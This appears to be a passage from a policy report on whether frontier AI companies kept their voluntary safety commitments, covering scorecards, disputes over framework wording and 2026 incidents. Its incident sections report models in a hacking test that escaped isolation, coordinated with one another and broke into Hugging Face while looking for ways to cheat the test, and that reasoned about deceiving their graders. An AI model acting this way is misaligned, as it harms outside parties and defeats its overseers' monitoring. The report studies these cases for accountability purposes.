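| | Online privacy (US) | Hate speech (EU) | Disinformation (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the evidence | FTC staff, plus a professor paid by the industry | Civil society groups and a few public bodies | Mainly the companies, with checks by regulators and consultants |
| Criteria set in advance | Four principles, but no pass mark | Most reports reviewed within 24 hours, but no target for removals | 15 commitments, but no common measures |
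| Time to an overall verdict | Two years | Three years | Two years |
| Verdict | Insufficient | Successful in its early years | Useful but seriously flawed |
| What followed | No general law | Code brought under the Digital Services Act in 2025 | Stronger code in 2022, brought under the act in 2025 |

These verdicts came much faster than those on the chemical industry's code because the authorities only compared what companies were doing with a standard, which is easier than measuring what difference the codes made.

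Better evidence didn't make legislation more likely. The FTC had a consistent set of principles and its own survey data, but it got no general law. The European Commission had much weaker data on disinformation, yet the EU passed the Digital Services Act, which carries large fines. The Act can't be credited to the 2020 assessment, because the Commission proposed it only three months later and had been preparing it for some time. The EU was already willing to legislate on platforms, whereas the FTC's new chairman was unwilling to ask Congress for a law.

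Of the three ways of gathering evidence, the hate speech exercise would be the easiest to adapt to frontier AI. Outside groups could send a publicly available model a fixed set of dangerous requests every few months and record how many it refused. They would need to use ordinary accounts so that the company could not recognise them and treat them differently. They should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. These tests would not cover a company's security or the models it has not released. To assess those, outsiders would need the kind of access that platforms were slow to give researchers.

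## Have frontier AI companies kept their promises so far?

The record is mixed. Most of the leading companies have published safety frameworks and reports on their models, as they promised. But in June 2026 at least two signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no public framework, more than a year after the deadline, and four of the largest developers had weakened their promises to stop if a model proved too dangerous. Outsiders know almost nothing about whether companies have kept other promises, such as protecting model weights from theft. The International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited (cited in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, a watchdog group).

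### Two scorecards from 2025

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made the 2023 White House commitments. It divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the commitments. For example, the promise about research on harms to society became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the question described.

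The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 out of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights. The 16 companies averaged 17% across three questions, and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues counted missing public evidence as zero, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Some signatories also build few models of their own. The zeros are good evidence that outsiders can't verify the promise, but little evidence of whether companies have broken it.

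*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies had promised, not what they did. It scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because frameworks relied on words like "severe" without specifying how to measure severity. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

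These percentages measure companies against an ideal drawn from industries with decades of experience, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Comparing companies with existing practice avoids this problem. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one competitor has already agreed to each of those practices, so a company would struggle to argue that they are impossible.

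The two scorecards can easily rate the same company differently. A developer that ignored its own strict framework would score well on Stelling and colleagues' scorecard. One that tested its models carefully and published the results, but had a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate", could score well on Wang and colleagues'. The White House scores are therefore mainly evidence about breach and unverifiability, and the framework scores about inadequacy. Neither scorecard can show whether companies behaved differently because of their promises.

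### What had changed by summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer and broader scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. The overall grades can be compared with those from the previous edition, in winter 2025:

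| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D | D+ | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | Not signed |
| xAI | D | F | Signed, framework published |
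| DeepSeek | D | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Signed, no framework |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, partly because it published a more detailed framework. Some of these changes mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage in the index still lists its grade as C+. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert to the panel, which may have affected the grades. xAI's fall is more substantial. It failed on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. It also didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the index began.

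Many of the grades concern things no company promised. For instance, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A low grade means that a company falls short of what the experts consider responsible, which is at most evidence of inadequacy.

The last column of the table is the most useful for finding broken promises. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul under the name Zhipu, and Mistral both promised to publish a framework by February 2025. METR's index had already listed their frameworks as missing, and neither company had published one by June 2026. This is the clearest breach in the record because anyone can check the promise, the deadline and the missing document. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework, so it may have written one for regulators, but its Seoul promise was to publish one.

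### Promises that companies have kept

The Seoul commitments probably led companies to write safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI already had one, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, dates its first version to May 17, 2024, days before the summit. The other nine companies on METR's list published theirs afterwards. Some might have done so anyway as legislators took an interest in the idea, but the timing suggests that the commitments also contributed.

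Companies have also published a lot about their models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly describe how criminals and governments have tried to misuse their products. Some reports have come late. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later the card had not appeared. OpenAI had launched Deep Research, a tool that compiles information from the web, weeks before publishing its report on it. The 2023 promise to publish reports sets no deadline, so lateness alone doesn't clearly break it, although a safety report is much less useful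 to people who have already used the model for a month.

Outside testing has become fairly common among the leading companies. Google DeepMind (2025) says that firms including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode have tested its models, including Gemini 3. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it uses a wide range of outside testers. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish what they find. OpenAI also said in the survey that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This timing is compatible with promises about public releases, but it doesn't address any danger from a model that the company's own staff are already using.

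The companies say they have kept their promise to share information about risks with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are part of an agreement, run by the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying AI abilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information. It did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

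A company can keep these promises without testing its models thoroughly. When the institute assessed each company's flagship model, no company had run a controlled trial to measure how much that model would help people cause harm.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain" and that it was activating the associated safeguards. It chose this classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level.

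One requirement OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets for models at that level is to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had deployed the model without them. The Midas Project argued that this violated both California's SB 53 and OpenAI's own policy.

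OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report, it had said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without human help. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate such autonomy, and acknowledged on page 29 of the report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

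OpenAI's condition is sensible as a policy, because a model that can find security flaws but soon loses track of a long task is less likely to carry out a harmful plan by itself. But the condition may not have been part of the promise. OpenAI explained it in the same report that announced the model, when the narrower reading was already convenient. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the original wording was unambiguous. The condition also depends on something OpenAI can't reliably measure, so it is unclear what would trigger the safeguards.

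This is a fairly strong case for breach. The main facts come from OpenAI's own documents, and the disagreement is about what one requirement means. But no independent body could rule on the dispute before the launch. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### Google and the evaluation of Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model spends longer on hard problems. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) commits the company to a further risk assessment of a new version if there are "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It also lets Google skip steps if Google judges that an earlier assessment is still appropriate.

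The improvement was large enough that it would be hard to argue performance had not materially increased, even though some abilities barely changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares the update with the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The score rose from 31.1% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and from 14.3% to 81.5% on problems from the 2025 International Math Olympiad. On academic questions about images, it rose only from 81.0% to 81.5%.

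Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation*, the evaluation sheet for the update, describes tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, physics and chemistry. Critics immediately asked where the safety results were. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that companies that disclose nothing escape the scrutiny honest companies receive. When the Midas Project asked, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch.

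The first answer was wrong. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives February 19 as the model's release date, and Google's page states that the February version of Deep Think is built on it. Subscribers had been using an unannounced new model for a week while Google's spokesperson referred journalists and campaigners to tests of the old one. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz reports that Google corrected its statement but maintained that its framework did not strictly require new tests. He called this position and the delay unacceptable.

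The results were reassuring once Google published them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" and reports that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical levels. The model had passed an early-warning threshold in cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Deep Think mode added no cyber ability, and it performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode when Google accounted for the extra computation.

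None of this shows whether Google broke its promise. If it ran these tests before February 12, it did what its framework required but told the public late, after giving an inaccurate explanation. If it ran them in the following week, it released the model before assessing it. The model card dates the results only to "February 2026". There is strong evidence that Google disclosed the tests poorly, but only weak evidence that it broke its promise. Google could settle the matter by publishing the test dates.

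Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on different grounds. A model's abilities depend partly on how much computing power it uses to answer, and anyone willing to build the right software around an existing model could already get better results than Deep Think's. Brown therefore thought developers should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing per problem. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, Deep Think would have added little risk. Mowshowitz answered that working out how to spend $1,000 well is much of the difficulty, so a product that does it automatically makes dangerous abilities easier to reach. Brown was also writing when people believed Deep Think ran on the old model. His general point still holds, because a framework that requires new tests only when a company releases a new version can miss improvements that come from using the old version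 differently.

### xAI's late framework and its honesty threshold

xAI had a draft framework in time for the Seoul deadline of February 2025, but Gallagher describes it as mostly placeholders. The fuller version came out that August. Whether xAI was six months late depends on whether a draft counts. METR included it in its list of published policies, labelled as a draft. The purpose of the promise was to state thresholds and responses before they were needed, and a document full of placeholders can't do that, so the charge of lateness seems fair.

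Unlike most frameworks, the August version of xAI's framework set a precise numerical limit. Gallagher reports that xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI's explanation was that the model was designed for coding, so the threshold didn't apply. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. An assistant that writes software can do damage by misreporting what it has changed, even if nobody asks it about politics or medicine.

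Gallagher's account mentions no exception for coding models in the framework. If there was none, this is the strongest of the three disputed cases, because the limit is numerical and the score is well above it. But the case relies on a critic's summary of xAI's position, and an explicit exception in the framework would change the verdict.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That was just within the limit, but a model that lies in almost half of the test's scenarios is hardly honest. A company could follow this rule perfectly and still release very deceptive models, so the threshold is a good example of a promise that is both verifiable and inadequate.

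OpenAI, Google and xAI all argued that a rule did not cover the model in question. Larch, the hypothetical developer that redefined "major release", did the same. Companies could prevent many of these disputes by stating in advance which models each rule covers and what would count as an exception. The three real cases can't show how often companies break their promises, because the Midas Project looks for violations and nobody has checked a random sample of releases.

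### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made. It required Anthropic to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level and the necessary safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that requirement in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version makes recommendations for the whole industry, including when to consider pausing, but does not commit Anthropic to following them on its own. By then Anthropic had also written a separate, thinner document to comply with California law.

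Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, defended the change. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's tests had shown a model had crossed certain thresholds, the company would have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

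Karnofsky identifies a serious flaw in if-then commitments. The worse the consequences of a positive test result, the more a company wants a negative one, and most of these tests leave room for judgement. A strict promise can therefore make a company's statements about its own models less reliable. But this is at least as strong a reason to give outsiders the final say over the test results as to remove the consequences. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework moves partly in that direction by providing for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The institute's experts praised this provision and still gave the framework the highest grade of any company's, a B−.

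Kaplan argues that if the least careful developer accounts for most of the danger, a pause by a careful one does little to reduce it and may leave the careless one in the lead. But this argument already applied in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise in a highly competitive industry. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company that made it. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing firms that pay for training would not tolerate limits on their returns. One of the institute's experts argued that Anthropic's decision had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

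Rewriting the policy didn't breach it, because Anthropic had always been free to revise it. But Anthropic also promised at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and it can't change that text by itself. Going ahead with such a model would break the Seoul commitments even though version 3.0 would permit it. A company can avoid this conflict by setting looser thresholds.

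### The other companies

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. All four companies were among the eight that METR had credited with setting conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework partly supports the claim about that company. Under the framework, a model that has reached a critical level for misuse counts as acceptable if, "for example", Google has reduced the risk to an appropriate level. The words "for example" leave room for other justifications, and the framework requires safeguards against misuse only for releasing the model, not for developing it further.

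Among other factors, Google may consider whether competitors' models have similar abilities and few safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. OpenAI's framework likewise allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. This reasoning is sound for any single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. But when several companies apply it to one another, safeguards can keep getting weaker even if no company ever does much worse than its rivals. Suppose that two developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one then releases a model that blocks only 90%, perhaps by mistake. The other can now match it without adding much risk by comparison, and if its next model blocks only 85%, the first can follow.

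In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. The condition was that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. If rivals would keep building, a joint pause makes more sense than a solitary one. But a company can't break a promise like this until the condition is met, so endorsing it commits the company to very little in the meantime.

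### Telling honest revision from retreat

Stelling and colleagues found that several revisions of safety frameworks made commitments weaker or less specific. They point out that unless companies record what they changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing down from them.

As with Larch, the first check is whether the new text permits something the old one ruled out. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published that April, seems to pass this check, at least on security. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, reports that the framework raised the standard for protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The framework also clarified when Google reassesses new versions of a model, the issue in the Deep Think dispute two months earlier. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy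 fails this check because it allows Anthropic to continue where the old policy would have made it stop.

Loosening a rule can still be an honest revision if the company has learned something about the danger. Suppose a framework requires extra security once a model passes a written biology exam, and experiments then show that models which pass are no help in a laboratory. Dropping the requirement would be reasonable, and the company could publish the experiments. Loosening a rule because of its cost is different, because the danger hasn't changed. Kaplan's reason is of this kind. Karnofsky's is mixed, since he describes a real measurement problem, but it arose because the consequences were expensive.

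Changing a safety rule just before a launch is also evidence of bad faith, though weaker evidence than it seems. Companies tend to notice that a rule is badly written when they first have to apply it, so even honest corrections will often come just before a launch. OpenAI's explanation of its misalignment safeguards could have been an honest correction. It would have been more convincing if OpenAI had added an equally protective measure at the same time or asked someone outside the company to confirm the narrower reading.

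Holding each model to the policy in force when its training began would remove much of the suspicion. A company could still improve its policy, but a weaker version would apply only to later models. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but any model already in training in February 2026 would have remained subject to the old policy.

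## Can incidents and near misses show failure before a catastrophe?

Before a catastrophe happens, incidents can show that voluntary commitments are failing, if someone knows what the company promised and which safeguards were running at the time. Several incidents from 2026 are public in enough detail to try assessing them this way. The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that the commitments work.

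### What a record without disasters is worth

A lagging indicator measures harm that has happened, such as deaths in chemical plants. A leading indicator is a sign of trouble visible before harm occurs, such as a safety valve that fails an inspection. For frontier AI, leading indicators include a model escaping its test environment, a missing safeguard that nobody noticed, and an outside tester finding a danger that the developer overlooked.

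Suppose that developers have released 30 frontier models without a disaster, and that each release carried the same independent risk, p. The chance of getting through all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

A risk of nearly one in ten per release would be alarming, yet 30 releases without a disaster can't rule it out. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of releases, which here gives 10%. The limit falls slowly as the record grows:

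| Releases without a disaster | Highest risk per release still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The 9.5% is an upper limit, not an estimate, so critics can't use it to show that the risk is high. The record also gives companies little evidence that the risk is low, because even if each release carried a 1% risk, 30 releases would pass without a disaster 74% of the time. The calculation also treats all releases alike, which makes the record look more reassuring than it is. New models are more capable than old ones, so years of safe releases are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

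Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide usable evidence sooner. If a company's models break out of their test environments ten times a year, and each breakout has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Anyone with access to the company's records can count the breakouts. The 1 in 200 figure is a disputable guess, but as long as the actual chance per breakout stays roughly constant, the count still shows whether the risk is growing.

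### Four questions about an incident

An incident doesn't by itself show that a commitment has failed. It helps to ask:

1. **Did a commitment cover the activity?** If not, nobody broke a promise, but the promises may be inadequate because they leave out something dangerous.
2. **Was the promised safeguard in place?** If not, the company is in breach, even if no harm followed.
3. **Would the safeguard have prevented the incident?** If it was running and failed, or would have made no difference, the promise was inadequate.
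4. **Did the company report the incident, and how soon?** If outsiders learned of it only by chance, similar incidents may still be secret.

There are many incidents to examine. Microsoft, which signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, refers to "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" in its December 2026 proposal for regulating frontier AI, *AI Safety Can't Wait*.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

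In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had switched off some safeguards to measure it fully. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the models to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the models were looking for ways to cheat. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

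OpenAI had several warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using a shared software service to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7.
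- On July 8, agents began getting onto the internet through a different flaw in the same service. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data.

It is debatable whether any commitment covered this. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but OpenAI did not place a model at that level until September 1, according to *Path to Astra*. The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level, but in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that these applied only to models with long-range autonomy. By July, its agents were sustaining an unauthorised hacking campaign for days, which suggests that they had such autonomy. OpenAI could still argue that the High-level rule covers large-scale internal use, not tests. The Joint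 Commitment, which OpenAI signed two months later, leaves less room for this argument because it calls for controls against hacking during both training and use.

OpenAI had isolated the test from the internet, but the isolation failed. It also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly in staff's coding work and not in research tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert, which did not happen on June 27. A new rule may therefore matter more than the new monitoring. Under this rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

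OpenAI's reporting was fairly good once it understood what had happened. A new alert on July 19 led it to the cause, and it told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. It later published a detailed account of the incident, including its own mistakes. It also let two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where noted. However, the public first heard about the break-in from Hugging Face, on July 16.

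This was strong evidence that OpenAI's promises were inadequate, though not a clear breach of them. The promises focused on how dangerous a model would be in the hands of users, but the harm came from a model that had no users.

### Anthropic's test environments and a missing filter

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. On July 30, Anthropic announced that models it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The OECD incident monitor entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the incidents between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic temporarily halted training and tightened its security.

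The safeguard here would probably have worked if Anthropic had set it up properly. Experts told Axios, in *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), that the incidents at both companies came from preventable weaknesses in the test environments. But the joint promises of 2023 and 2024, which called on companies to test for dangerous abilities, set no standard for containing a model during the tests, so a company could endanger outsiders while keeping its promises.

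*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page report of the same name, reports that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. When it found the gap, it retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic's framework required the filter for the affected models, the gap was an accidental breach. How much it mattered depends on how many requests went unfiltered and what other protections were in place.

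The missing filter is a particularly useful leading indicator because it had no known victims. For eleven months, anyone judging the safeguard by the lack of attacks would have concluded that it was working.

### What evaluators can learn from inside

Outsiders could not have discovered the missing filter or the June 27 alert by themselves. Companies have recently begun to let independent evaluators see more. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might act against the companies using them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study. Anthropic went further that October and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, although it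 can require narrow redactions.

These terms improve on those of an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a document that Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR's most important finding so far concerns the speed of Anthropic's research. Faster progress harms nobody directly, but it leaves less time to develop safeguards, so Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI is a plausible cause and the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

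In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the most likely figure just below two and thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

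METR also spent 11 weeks on a broader investigation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

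Because the range was that wide, METR did not prove that Anthropic's public statement was false. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's main discovery, which only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have made, was that Anthropic had sounded surer in public than in private on a question that would determine whether one of its own commitments was triggered.

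In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same risk. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk.

The public still can't check most of METR's work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a sensible reason because competitors would value a guide to speeding up AI research. The redactions also mean that readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions, though that is better than taking Anthropic's. METR lists which important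 evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a programme with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

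The assessors' announcements support this. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, who get six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce takes no payment and may report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

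Transluce will test at least one internal-only model, but it may not publish any results about such models. This restriction is especially important because an internal-only model drove the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, it could report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, but not to the public.

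Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that the programme meets OpenAI's obligations under the Joint Commitment but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. The pilot could still lead to fuller access, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. If that assessment is no broader than the pilot, it will be hard to deny that OpenAI has broken the pledge.

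### How much weight to give anonymous employees

Employees may know about problems that evaluators haven't thought to ask about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released, and the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks.

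Having that many sources at two rival companies makes it hard to dismiss the story as the work of a few people with a grudge. But worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, so the number of sources is weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think. "Many employees" could mean a twentieth of the staff or more than half. Sources who took part in the same internal debates may also be repeating one another's concerns.

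OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident supports some of the testimony, as it confirms that the company failed to contain an unreleased model. The sources also said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write deceptive cover stories. In July, however, OpenAI found that the models were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. Both claims could be true if the sources were describing newer models.

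Even if the sources' claims are all true, they don't show that either company has broken a promise. Both promised at Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous, and so far they have not released the ones in question. The testimony would be much more damaging if a company released one of them without adding safeguards. Continued internal use is a separate worry. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

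Anonymous testimony is most useful for deciding what to investigate. Embedded evaluators could then ask a random sample of employees the same specific questions in confidence to find out how common the doubts are. The terms of OpenAI's programme would make the answers hard to publish. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. The rule guards against rumours but also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees can reveal. Apollo can, however, tell the public when OpenAI declines to attest to something.

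### More incidents or better reporting?

The number of known incidents jumped in the summer of 2026 partly because people had started looking for them. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had documented 19 actions by the two companies' models during testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A chart based on disclosure dates would show a sudden rise in incidents in late July, although Anthropic's had begun in April.

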